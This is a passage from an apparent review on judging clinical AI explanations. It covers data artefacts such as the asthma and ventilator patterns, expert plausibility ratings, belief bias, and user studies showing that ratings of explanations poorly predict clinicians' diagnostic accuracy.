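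The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. The project still chose logistic regression for use with patients. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the researchers could correct this by changing one weight. They could have corrected the neural networks for asthma too, but they feared that the networks had learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed.

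Caruana and colleagues later trained a new readable model on 14,199 of the project's patients and found other suspicious patterns in the data. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care, but say this needs further investigation.

Users of the new model can delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. They can't work out from the records how much to raise it, because few patients with asthma went without prompt treatment, and Caruana points out that collecting the right data would be unethical. In later slides, Caruana (2022) calls it a good model for health insurers but says it needs repair before it is used to guide treatment. Insurers want to know how many patients will die under the care they now receive, and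 the asthma pattern is correct for that purpose.

### Comparing clinicians' judgments with patient records

The asthma rule was found because someone happened to read it. In *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning*, Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues (2019) searched for such patterns systematically by comparing clinicians' judgments with patients' outcomes.

They first trained a model of 126 rules on 24,508 intensive-care cases from a Boston hospital. Each rule picked out a group of patients by three to five features, such as being over 75 with very low blood pressure and a poor coma score. Fifteen clinicians in San Francisco then saw each group's typical values beside those of all patients. Without seeing the group's actual death rate, they rated how belonging to it would affect the risk of death, on a five-point scale from "highly decrease" to "highly increase" with "no effect" in the middle.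 The neutral wording left little room for clinicians to simply agree with a suggested answer. They took 41 minutes on average.

The researchers ranked the rules twice, by the clinicians' average answer and by the actual death rate. The rankings broadly matched. When the researchers sorted the rules into five groups by the clinicians' estimates, the death rate rose from each group to the next. They then examined the 12 rules with the largest differences in rank, six in each direction. These are the main types they found:

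| Patients the rule described | Clinicians' estimate, compared with the records | Researchers' explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest coma scores | Too high | The database gave patients on ventilators the lowest score |
| Elderly, but otherwise fairly stable | Too high | Clinicians overestimated the risk of age alone |
| High urea or bilirubin in the blood | Too low | Clinicians underestimated known risk factors |
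| Good oxygen levels | Too low | The measurement identified patients on ventilators |

The clinicians ranked one group with very low coma scores 43 places higher for risk than it ranked in the records. They were right that a low score normally means a patient does not respond to stimuli, but the database also gave the lowest possible score to patients with a breathing tube, because staff could not assess their responsiveness. These patients had a death rate of 19%, compared with 28% for patients without a tube who had a coma score below 8.

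The oxygen problem was harder to spot. The measurement is the ratio of the oxygen in a patient's blood to the oxygen in the air they breathe, and a high ratio is a good sign. It was missing for 54% of patients, so the researchers had filled in the average, 332.6. One disputed rule selected patients with a ratio above 336.67. Because the filled-in value was just below that threshold, the rule selected only patients with a measured ratio, and about 60% of them were on ventilators. The death rate was 13% for the selected patients on ventilators and 4.6% for the rest of those selected. The combined rate is therefore 0.6 × 13 + 0.4 × 4.6 = 9.6%, close to the 10% the researchers report for the whole group. The clinicians had treated the ratio as a measure of lung health, but in the model it served as an indicator of who was on a ventilator.

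*Epidemiology and biological plausibility in assessing causality* argues that biological plausibility helps in judging causes but is overrated for judging whether epidemiological evidence is valid. The coma scores show that an implausible result can at least point researchers to a possible fault in the data. The team that maintains the database, not the clinicians, confirmed the fault, and the researchers verified it in a later release of the records.

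The two explanations that attribute the disagreement to clinician error are less certain. Hospitals may admit only the fitter 85-year-olds to intensive care. If so, age could be as dangerous as the clinicians thought, and the low death rate would have the same kind of cause as the asthma pattern. Three more of the disputed rules combined a low coma score with a low heart rate. The researchers discuss these as cases where clinicians overestimated the risk, but the coding of patients on ventilators could also have affected these rules.

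The most disputed 10% of rules will always number about a dozen, even if the clinicians are nearly perfect, so this count does not measure how often clinicians or databases are wrong.

### Does removing disputed rules improve the model?

Gennatas and colleagues also tested whether the clinicians' judgments could improve predictions. When they removed the rules with the most disagreement, the model did worse on other patients from the same data but better on patients the hospital treated in the following four years. The reduced model also reached its best performance with about 400 training patients, compared with 800 for the full model. Performance fell again when they kept only the 53 rules with the closest agreement.

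One would expect this if some disputed rules reflected quirks of the original database. But all the patients came from one hospital, and the significance tests compared repeated samples of the same records, so the tests don't show how much the gain would vary between hospitals.

Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025), in *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness*, applied the method to children on ventilators. Twenty-five clinicians judged 46 rules for predicting which children could successfully come off the ventilator 12 hours later. Removing the three most disputed rules changed the AUC from 0.817 to 0.814 in the unit that supplied the training data, and from 0.791 to 0.799 in a second unit. The researchers consider the gain in the second unit unlikely to matter clinically.

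The most disputed rule described children who had been on a ventilator for only 12 hours. The clinicians ranked their chance of success 43rd out of 46, where 46 was the best. None of these children succeeded in the training data, though some did in both sets of test patients. The researchers suggest that the clinicians may have misread the 12 hours as the time when someone had judged the child ready.

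Patient selection probably contributed as well. The study excluded children who had spent less than 24 hours on a ventilator, so a child who was 12 hours in and came off successfully within the next 12 would not have been in the data. The clinicians may have been thinking of those children.

Digitale and colleagues acknowledge that experts can err and may share a bias. Their method is vulnerable to this because it penalises a disputed rule more heavily when the clinicians agree with each other. If all 25 had learned the same mistake, their agreement would have made the model more likely to lose a correct rule.

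A more cautious approach is to remove a rule only if it is both implausible and inaccurate. *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach for an intensive-care warning system. Three experts scored each of 389 rules from 1 (poor fit with clinical knowledge) to 3 (strong fit). The researchers excluded a rule only if all three experts gave it a 1 and its accuracy was in the bottom third, so they would keep a rule that predicted well even if every expert found it implausible.

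The criterion can remove at most 130 of the 389 rules, but only 180 remained, so the researchers must have removed some for other reasons. A panel of 15 experts then revised the remaining rules. The final system performed better than the unreviewed rules, but the study cannot show how much of the improvement came from the plausibility scores.

### Signals that clinicians cannot see

Sometimes clinicians can't judge a statement because the model uses information they do not perceive. The Boston data did not originally record who was on a ventilator, but Gennatas and colleagues could predict it from the other variables with 97% accuracy, while always guessing "no ventilator" would have been right roughly 70% of the time. A clinician could not have seen this from any single value in the record, so when she read a statement about the oxygen ratio, she had no hint that the model was using the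 ratio to detect ventilators.

Medical images also contain information that radiologists cannot see. In 2022, the radiologist Judy Gichoya and her colleagues reported that neural networks could recognise patients' self-reported race from X-rays. Differences in body size and disease did not explain the result. William Lotter found in 2024 that the way X-rays are taken and processed influences such predictions, so part of the signal may come from the equipment rather than the body. If a lung disease classifier used this information, a heatmap might still highlight the lungs. A radiologist would find that reasonable but could not see what the classifier had extracted from them.

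Hidden signals can also be medically useful. Wang and colleagues, some of whom work for the monitor manufacturer Mindray, built a warning system that uses vital signs recorded every second. In patients from another hospital, a model with trend features had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.80 without them. Bedside monitors do not show these trends directly. A clinician who has never seen such a trend has little basis for rating a statement about it, so a low rating would mainly reflect unfamiliarity.

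The researchers translated the 180 rules into nine descriptions, such as rising heart rate with falling blood pressure. Clinicians can judge these easily, but one description covers many rules with different thresholds. A high rating for "blood pressure is falling" would not show that the model's threshold was sensible.

### Belief bias

People also judge arguments by whether they believe the conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. In a classic test, people judge whether a conclusion follows from its premises, regardless of whether either is true. From "all birds are animals" and "no animals can fly", it follows that no birds can fly. People reject this argument more often than the same argument about cats.

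Researchers use plausibility ratings to measure clinicians' prior beliefs. Those beliefs become a bias when researchers use the ratings to judge something else, such as which explanation method is more faithful.

González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, showed how prior beliefs can change the outcome of such a comparison. They used three models that answer questions about a short text. One was good, one was mediocre, and the third, the odd model, had learned to pick out the first place where the last word of the question appeared in the text, whatever the right answer was. Lay participants saw the words marked as important by one of two attribution methods, Integrated Gradients or plain gradients. Plain gradients measure only how sensitive the output is to each word at its actual value.

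| Participants' task | Correct with Integrated Gradients | Correct with plain gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the good model's answer | 84% | 79% |
| Predict the odd model's answer | 58% | 69% |
| Tell the good model from the odd one | 95% | 89% |
| Tell the good model from the mediocre one | 52% | 85% |

A researcher who had tested only the good model would have preferred Integrated Gradients, but participants could often predict that model's answers by answering the questions themselves. This no longer worked with the odd model, and plain gradients did better there. Without an explanation, participants predicted the odd model's answer only 16% of the time. They gave the correct answer to the question 48% of the time, even though the researchers had asked for the model's answer and showed it to them after each question.

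Participants using Integrated Gradients did no better than chance when comparing the good and mediocre models. In about half of their comments, they called the highlighted words irrelevant. González and colleagues note that those words may still have been more faithful to the model, and that engineers might have made better use of them.

None of the participants were clinicians, and reading short texts is not much like assessing patients. Clinicians have stronger beliefs about their subject, which could increase the bias, but they also have more practice in weighing evidence. The paper cites research in which people relied more on their prior beliefs under time pressure, so clinicians who complete a questionnaire between patients may be especially prone to the bias.

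Researchers can adapt the odd model for studies with clinicians. For example, they could train a second mortality model to rely heavily on the day of admission, then ask clinicians to predict its output using its explanations. Medical knowledge alone would not be enough to predict the output, so clinicians who succeeded would have learned something from the explanations.

### What to do with an implausible statement

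When clinicians reject a statement, the researcher has to find out whether the problem is in the sentence, the explanation method, the data or the clinicians' own knowledge. Ratings alone were not enough to tell in the cardiomyopathy study, so the researcher needs further checks and can start with the ones that take the least work.

Suppose most cardiologists reject the statement "His blood pressure of 142 lowers his risk of dying" about the man with heart failure.

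1. Ask a few of them why. They may know of no reason for it, believe the opposite, or have read it as advice to leave high blood pressure untreated.
2. Check the translation. The researcher compares the sentence with the attribution, including the sign, the units and the patients who serve as the comparison. "Compared with other patients admitted with heart failure" may be all that is missing.
3. Check the faithfulness with the same kind of input test as for his sodium. If the explanation fails, and no related feature is standing in for blood pressure, the explanation method is the likely culprit.
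4. Check the data. The researcher finds out how staff recorded blood pressure, what the software does with missing values and which patients the study left out. She also looks for treatments that could produce the pattern, and compares death rates among patients who received similar care.
5. Test the pattern in new patients, preferably at another hospital. She should write down the expected result first, because almost any result is easy to explain afterwards.

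If the pattern fails in new patients, the model has probably learned a quirk of its training data, and the researcher should consider removing the pattern from the model. If it holds, and she has found no fault in the data, the clinicians may be able to learn from it. Even then, the pattern isn't necessarily causal. She needs a trial or other evidence about treatment to find out whether changing a patient's blood pressure would affect his risk.

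The fifth check cannot replace the fourth. The asthma pattern would probably reappear at any hospital that treats patients with asthma promptly, so a test on new patients would seem to confirm it. But the pattern would no longer hold once a hospital used the model to decide who gets prompt treatment.

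## Whether high ratings go with better decisions

A high rating would still be useful if clinicians made better decisions with the explanations they rated highly, even if it shows little about the model or about medicine. To test this, a researcher has to record clinicians' decisions as well as their ratings.

She also has to include cases where the model is wrong, because an explanation that simply makes clinicians follow the model more often will look good if every prediction is correct.

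### Plausible arguments that experts would not use

Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues (2025), in *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support*, compared plausibility ratings with what experts said they would do. Eight physicians from two German epilepsy departments read reports on ten real patients who had briefly lost consciousness. The possible causes were an epileptic seizure, a faint, and a psychogenic seizure, which looks epileptic but isn't. The physicians gave and explained their own diagnosis before they saw three written arguments for the diagnosis under discussion:

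- An attribution argument named two features that supported the diagnosis.
- A counterfactual argument described how the patient would have to differ for each of the other diagnoses to be more likely.
- An exclusion argument named two features that ruled out each of the other diagnoses.

The physicians rated each argument from 1 to 5 on whether it was comprehensible, plausible and complete, and on whether they would use a similar one to explain the case to a colleague. They found the attribution arguments the most plausible and rated the other two types noticeably lower. But most of them gave all three types low scores for use with a colleague.

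In interviews, the physicians said they had no information about how reliable the explanations or how certain the predictions were. A physician can find a sentence plausible and still not want to repeat it if she doesn't know how often the system is wrong. The physicians also objected that every case came with the same kinds of argument, whether the case was simple or ambiguous.

The colleague question may also have measured something other than willingness to rely on the system. The physicians rated the arguments' completeness as low to moderate, and an expert would probably tell a colleague about more than two features. They also gave the exclusion arguments low ratings, but their own explanations often ruled out other diagnoses, so they may have disliked the particular features or the stiff wording rather than the type of argument.

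The researchers had also made the attribution arguments more likely to seem plausible. If the features that most influenced the model were not on the experts' list of relevant features, the researchers replaced them with less influential ones from the list. The ratings therefore partly reflect this selection.

The study doesn't show whether any of the arguments would have changed a diagnosis. The physicians had already committed to their diagnoses, and in eight of the ten cases all of them were right.

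### Ratings and behaviour

In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) observed 19 physicians in a simulated intensive-care room. The physicians assessed a mannequin representing a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and prescribed fluid and a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then showed them an invented AI recommendation, either safe or unsafe, with four explanations, and they confirmed or changed their doses. Eye-tracking glasses recorded where they looked.

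The physicians rated the explanations' overall usefulness at 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4. They looked at the AI screen more often when the recommendation was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations compared with 704. However, they did not look appreciably more at the explanations, which are supposed to help them recognise bad advice. Their ratings of an explanation's usefulness did not correlate with how often they looked at it for any of the four explanations.

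This is weak evidence against the ratings, because a physician may understand a clear chart at a glance and stare at a confusing one. The researchers also acknowledge that 19 physicians were too few to detect a difference in attention to the explanations. Nagendran and colleagues cite stronger evidence from their own earlier prescribing experiment, in which rated usefulness poorly predicted what physicians did.

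*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* reports a similar pattern from a physical simulation. Physicians stopped unsafe recommendations more often than safe ones, but they let some unsafe ones through and again paid no more attention to the explanations when the advice was unsafe. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* argues more generally that ratings of trust and usefulness cannot show whether someone went back to the original image to check the advice.

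In one study, though, clinicians' opinions of the explanations did correspond to their performance. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar to estimate fetal age from ultrasound images. Each participant assessed 65 images unaided, then with the model's estimate, then with an explanation as well. The explanation compared parts of the image with parts of images from the model's training data.

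| Stage | Average error |
|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 23.5 days |
| With the model's estimate | 15.7 days |
| With the estimate and an explanation | 14.3 days |

The model's estimates clearly helped. The further gain from the explanations was not statistically significant on average, and some participants did worse with them. Participants who agreed more strongly that the explanations had helped them tended to improve more (r = −0.74 between agreement and the change in error, with a 95% interval from about −0.2 to −0.9 because there were ten people). None of the characteristics recorded beforehand, including experience, predicted who would benefit.

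Nicolson and colleagues suggest that participants knew when the explanations were helping. The explanations may instead have persuaded some participants to follow the model more closely. One participant agreed with the model on 49% of images before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards. The model's average error was only 9.4 days, so moving towards its estimates would usually have improved a participant's results, even if the participant had learned nothing from the explanations.

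The researchers measured this more directly by counting how often participants relied on the model when it was more accurate than they were and ignored it when it was less accurate. With explanations, the share rose from 65.8% to 69.2%, but the change was not significant. Participants also became slightly more confident, while their average agreement with "I trust the algorithm" fell slightly but not significantly. A researcher who asked only about confidence could therefore have reached the opposite conclusion about whether the explanations succeeded from one who asked only about trust.

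### Written explanations of wrong chest X-ray findings

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, tested 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each assessed 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions: the AI's suggested finding alone, with a heatmap, with a written explanation, or with both. The study deliberately included wrong suggestions, 30% in every condition. Participants said whether the finding was present and rated how useful the explanation had been in judging the AI's suggestion.

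Participants rated the written explanations the most useful. In a survey afterwards, 78% ranked the version with written explanations first or second of the four. Participants estimated that the heatmap version was 17% less accurate than the written version, although both used the same classifier.

Participants' decisions did not match these preferences. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. When the AI was wrong, participants were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with written explanations than with heatmaps, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both together. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, participants did better with written explanations than with heatmaps, because they were more inclined to agree with the AI despite the poor explanation.

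Three experienced radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was factually correct, so the study also shows how expert ratings relate to other clinicians' decisions. Highly rated explanations improved participants' decisions when the AI was right and worsened them when it was wrong. When a written explanation was comparatively correct but the AI's finding was wrong, participants were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than with no explanation.

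A highly rated explanation can still lead to a wrong decision, because a true observation may be used to support a false conclusion. An explanation might correctly describe a hazy area in the lung but cite it as evidence of pneumonia when the cause is fluid from heart failure. An expert who checks the description has good reason to rate it highly, but a less experienced doctor may take it as confirmation that the patient has pneumonia.

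Combining text with a heatmap worked best when correct findings had good explanations and wrong findings had poor ones. Participants were then 6.3 points more accurate than with no explanation. Kayser and colleagues suggest that participants used the heatmap and the text together to judge whether the AI was right. However, a developer cannot rely on the quality of explanations matching the correctness of findings, because nobody knows in advance which findings are wrong.

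### Explanations that revealed a biased model

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether an obviously implausible explanation protects clinicians from being misled by a bad prediction. The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease each were to be the cause.

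Each participant saw two cases without AI, three with a standard model's predictions and three with predictions from a systematically biased model. The researchers randomly chose which participants also saw image-based explanations. The table shows how accuracy changed from the baseline of 73.0%.

| Model | Predictions only | Predictions with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
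| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanations therefore recovered only about two of the 11 points lost to the biased model, and that recovery was not statistically significant. Its 95% interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the explanations could have increased the loss slightly or reversed more than half of it.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations showed the biased models were using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. If the clinicians had rated these explanations for plausibility, they might well have given them low marks. But the trial's main outcome was diagnostic accuracy, which doesn't show whether they overlooked the fault, misunderstood it, or noticed it and followed the model anyway. A questionnaire alone could show that clinicians noticed a fault,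 but not that they would act on it.

### Lay people and physicians judging skin conditions

The largest of these studies, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), compared people with and without medical training. *Nature Medicine* published the work in August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*. The researchers first tested 623 lay people. Participants judged whether each of 12 images showed melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about 10 of them and wrong about 2. Participants saw its prediction either alone or with one of three explanations: a heatmap, similar images, or a rationale by the language model GPT-4V. The table shows how their accuracy changed, in percentage points.

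| What participants saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written rationale | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The more an explanation helped when the AI was right, the more it hurt when the AI was wrong. This is what we would expect if the explanations mainly differed in how persuasive they were. The written rationale came out ahead because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong:

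(10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1) / 12 = 7.7.

If people had reacted the same way to a less accurate AI, the written rationale would have led to worse decisions than the prediction alone whenever the AI's accuracy was below about 58%.

GPT-4V wrote the rationales for another model's predictions, so they did not describe how that model worked. They rarely mentioned signs absent from the image, but often cited ambiguous ones. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual mole for melanoma, and the rationale pointed out that the mole's two halves did not match. In Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, lead author Orson Xu says fluency can make an answer "feel more reasonable without making it more correct".

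The researchers gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, in which they typed up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 images. The physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time without AI, and 21.5 percentage points more often with it. Wrong AI predictions had almost no effect on their accuracy, whichever explanation they saw. The researchers conclude that the physicians' expertise protected them.

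However, the physicians' accuracy was already very low, so following wrong predictions could not reduce it much. The lay participants started at 69.7%, so wrong predictions could lower their accuracy much more.

The same problem affects the study's measure of deference, which counts participants as deferential if they misdiagnosed every image that the AI got wrong. Each physician saw only two or three such images. A physician who ignored the AI and had an 11.5% chance of getting each one right would still miss them all about three times in four. The researchers also tested 320 medical students, who were more deferential than the physicians. Part of that difference may be because the students were less able to find the right diagnosis on their own.

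Three dermatologists had rated the explanations for correctness and for how well they supported a diagnosis. Among physicians, results followed the same pattern for explanations with high and low ratings. When the AI was right, written rationales helped lay people more than heatmaps and similar images did, and this advantage was clearest for explanations with low ratings. The dermatologists' ratings were therefore a poor guide to how much an explanation would influence someone.

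Among physicians who saw written rationales, the share counted as deferential was 19 percentage points higher if they saw the AI's answer before rather than after forming their own. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis first, although the order made no significant difference to the physicians' final accuracy.

*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) treats deference as dependent on the user and the task, and notes that it can be appropriate when the advice is good. Better accuracy and excessive reliance can therefore occur together, and Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) report both in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*.

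### Experiments in which explanations improved accuracy

Two studies of melanoma diagnosis used explanations designed to resemble a dermatologist's. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), the explanations closely matched clinicians' own. Compared with a conventional AI system, they increased clinicians' trust and confidence but did not significantly improve their accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists were significantly more accurate with explanations than with predictions alone. Plausible explanations can evidently go with better decisions, but the researchers could not have inferred the 2024 gain in accuracy from the 2023 gain in trust.

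The strongest evidence in favour of written explanations comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose the same 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan. They randomly assigned each radiologist to work without AI or with one of three kinds of answer from GPT-4: a brief diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

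Radiologists who saw the step-by-step answers were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. They were also 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the brief diagnosis and 9.7 points more accurate than those who saw the list.

Spitzer and colleagues think the steps helped radiologists recognise GPT-4's mistakes. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4, or as the first item on its list.

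| GPT-4's answer | Diagnosis and explanation both right | Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | Diagnosis and explanation both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief diagnosis | 90.1% | 81.2% | 30.6% |
| List of five | 87.7% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 94.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists were much better at rejecting wrong diagnoses with the step-by-step answers than with the lists, but no better than radiologists who saw only a brief diagnosis. They also followed correct diagnoses at least as often when the reasoning was wrong as when it was right, which suggests they were not checking the steps carefully. These results rest on few cases, since GPT-4's step-by-step answers were wrong for only four of the 20 patients.

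Some of the advantage of step-by-step answers came from better advice. GPT-4 diagnosed 80% of the patients correctly when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it answered briefly. The advantage remained when the researchers allowed for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct, but it was no longer significant when they used only patients for whom all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. They point out that this leaves out cases where the AI's help mattered more.

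The radiologists rated the AI's help about equally in all three groups, even though accuracy differed. Here too, the researchers needed the diagnoses to find out which format worked best, because the ratings gave them no reason to prefer the step-by-step answers. Each radiologist saw only one format, so differences in how leniently they rated may have hidden a small preference.

### Accepting advice and being right

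*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) measured whether clinicians accepted advice, not whether their decisions were correct. Sixty-three surgeons and physicians made decisions about ordering blood before surgery, first by themselves and again after seeing a recommendation. The recommendation came alone, with SHAP values, or with SHAP values and a clinical explanation. Each clinician saw six cases in each format, and the researchers varied the order of the formats.

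The usual measure of acceptance in such experiments is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final decision − initial decision) / (recommendation − initial decision).

The score for accepting advice is 0 if the clinician ignores the recommendation and 1 if she adopts it completely. Among the most senior clinicians, it averaged 0.34 for the recommendation alone, 0.57 when SHAP values were added, and 0.73 when a clinical explanation was added too. Clinicians who gave higher ratings for trust, satisfaction and usability also tended to accept more of the advice.

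Ratings and behaviour therefore agreed in this study, but that doesn't mean the decisions improved. Suppose a surgeon plans to order two units of blood and the system recommends six. With a weight of 0.34, she would order 2 + 0.34 × 4 = 3.4 units on average, and with a weight of 0.73 she would order 4.9. The clinical explanation has helped if the patient needs six units, but has made the error larger if the patient needs two. The acceptance score and the satisfaction ratings would be the same in both cases.

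A language model can write a reason to accept almost any diagnosis. In *Deciphering Diagnoses*, Umerenkov, Zubkova and Nesterov (2023) gave GPT-3.5 each patient's complaints and recorded diagnosis and asked it to explain why the two matched. Three doctors judged 500 diagnoses with these explanations, then judged mostly the same diagnoses without them.

| | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 | Doctor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
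| Accepted only with the explanation | 38 | 39 | 48 |
| Accepted only without it | 11 | 17 | 7 |

Some of these changes were noise. When the doctors judged 131 of the diagnoses again over a month later, with newly written explanations, they gave the same answer 93–98% of the time. But noise should produce changes about equally in both directions, and all three doctors' changes mainly favoured the explained diagnosis. They had all judged the explained cases first, so they may also have become stricter with practice.

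Umerenkov and colleagues did not test whether the extra agreement was justified. The diagnoses came from doctors who had seen the patients, so many were probably right. However, the researchers worded their request to GPT-3.5 as if the diagnosis fitted the complaints, which would have encouraged a supporting explanation even for a wrong diagnosis.

### When a rationale changes the rating itself

A persuasive rationale can also change how plausible people find the claim it supports. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, lay participants rated answers to everyday questions from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). GPT-4o had written one argument for each answer and one against it. The researchers used 100 questions, half about social situations and half about general knowledge, with one right and one wrong answer to each. They collected 3,000 new ratings, with these averages:

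| What participants read | Social, right answer | Social, wrong answer | General, right answer | General, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No argument | 4.11 | 2.34 | 4.35 | 2.41 |
| Argument for | 3.84 | 2.81 | 3.91 | 2.86 |
| Argument against | 2.72 | 1.85 | 3.28 | 1.96 |
| Both arguments | 3.36 | 2.39 | 3.70 | 2.24 |

The ratings without an argument came from earlier participants, so the safest comparison is between ratings given after an argument for an answer and ratings given after an argument against it. The same answers scored 0.6 to 1.1 points higher after an argument for them, depending on the column. A tendency to agree with the answers themselves would have raised both ratings equally. The arguments contained no new facts about the situation, only circumstances that might make an answer more or less likely.

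People who read an argument for a right answer rated it lower than earlier participants who had read no argument. The researchers suggest that calling an obvious answer "plausible" undersells it and makes people doubt it. The later participants may also have used the ends of the scale less, which would lower the ratings of right answers and raise those of wrong ones.

Clinicians may be harder to sway on medical questions, and the experiment doesn't show by how much. But its participants also knew their subject well, because the questions were about everyday life. If a cardiologist reads a fluent rationale about the man with heart failure and then rates "His low sodium raises his risk" at 4, her rating may partly reflect what the rationale just persuaded her of.

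The researcher can check by asking the cardiologist for the rating both before and after showing her the rationale. The first rating records what she already believed, and the change shows how far the rationale moved her. If some of the rationales are foils, the researcher can also see whether she moves just as far towards false statements.
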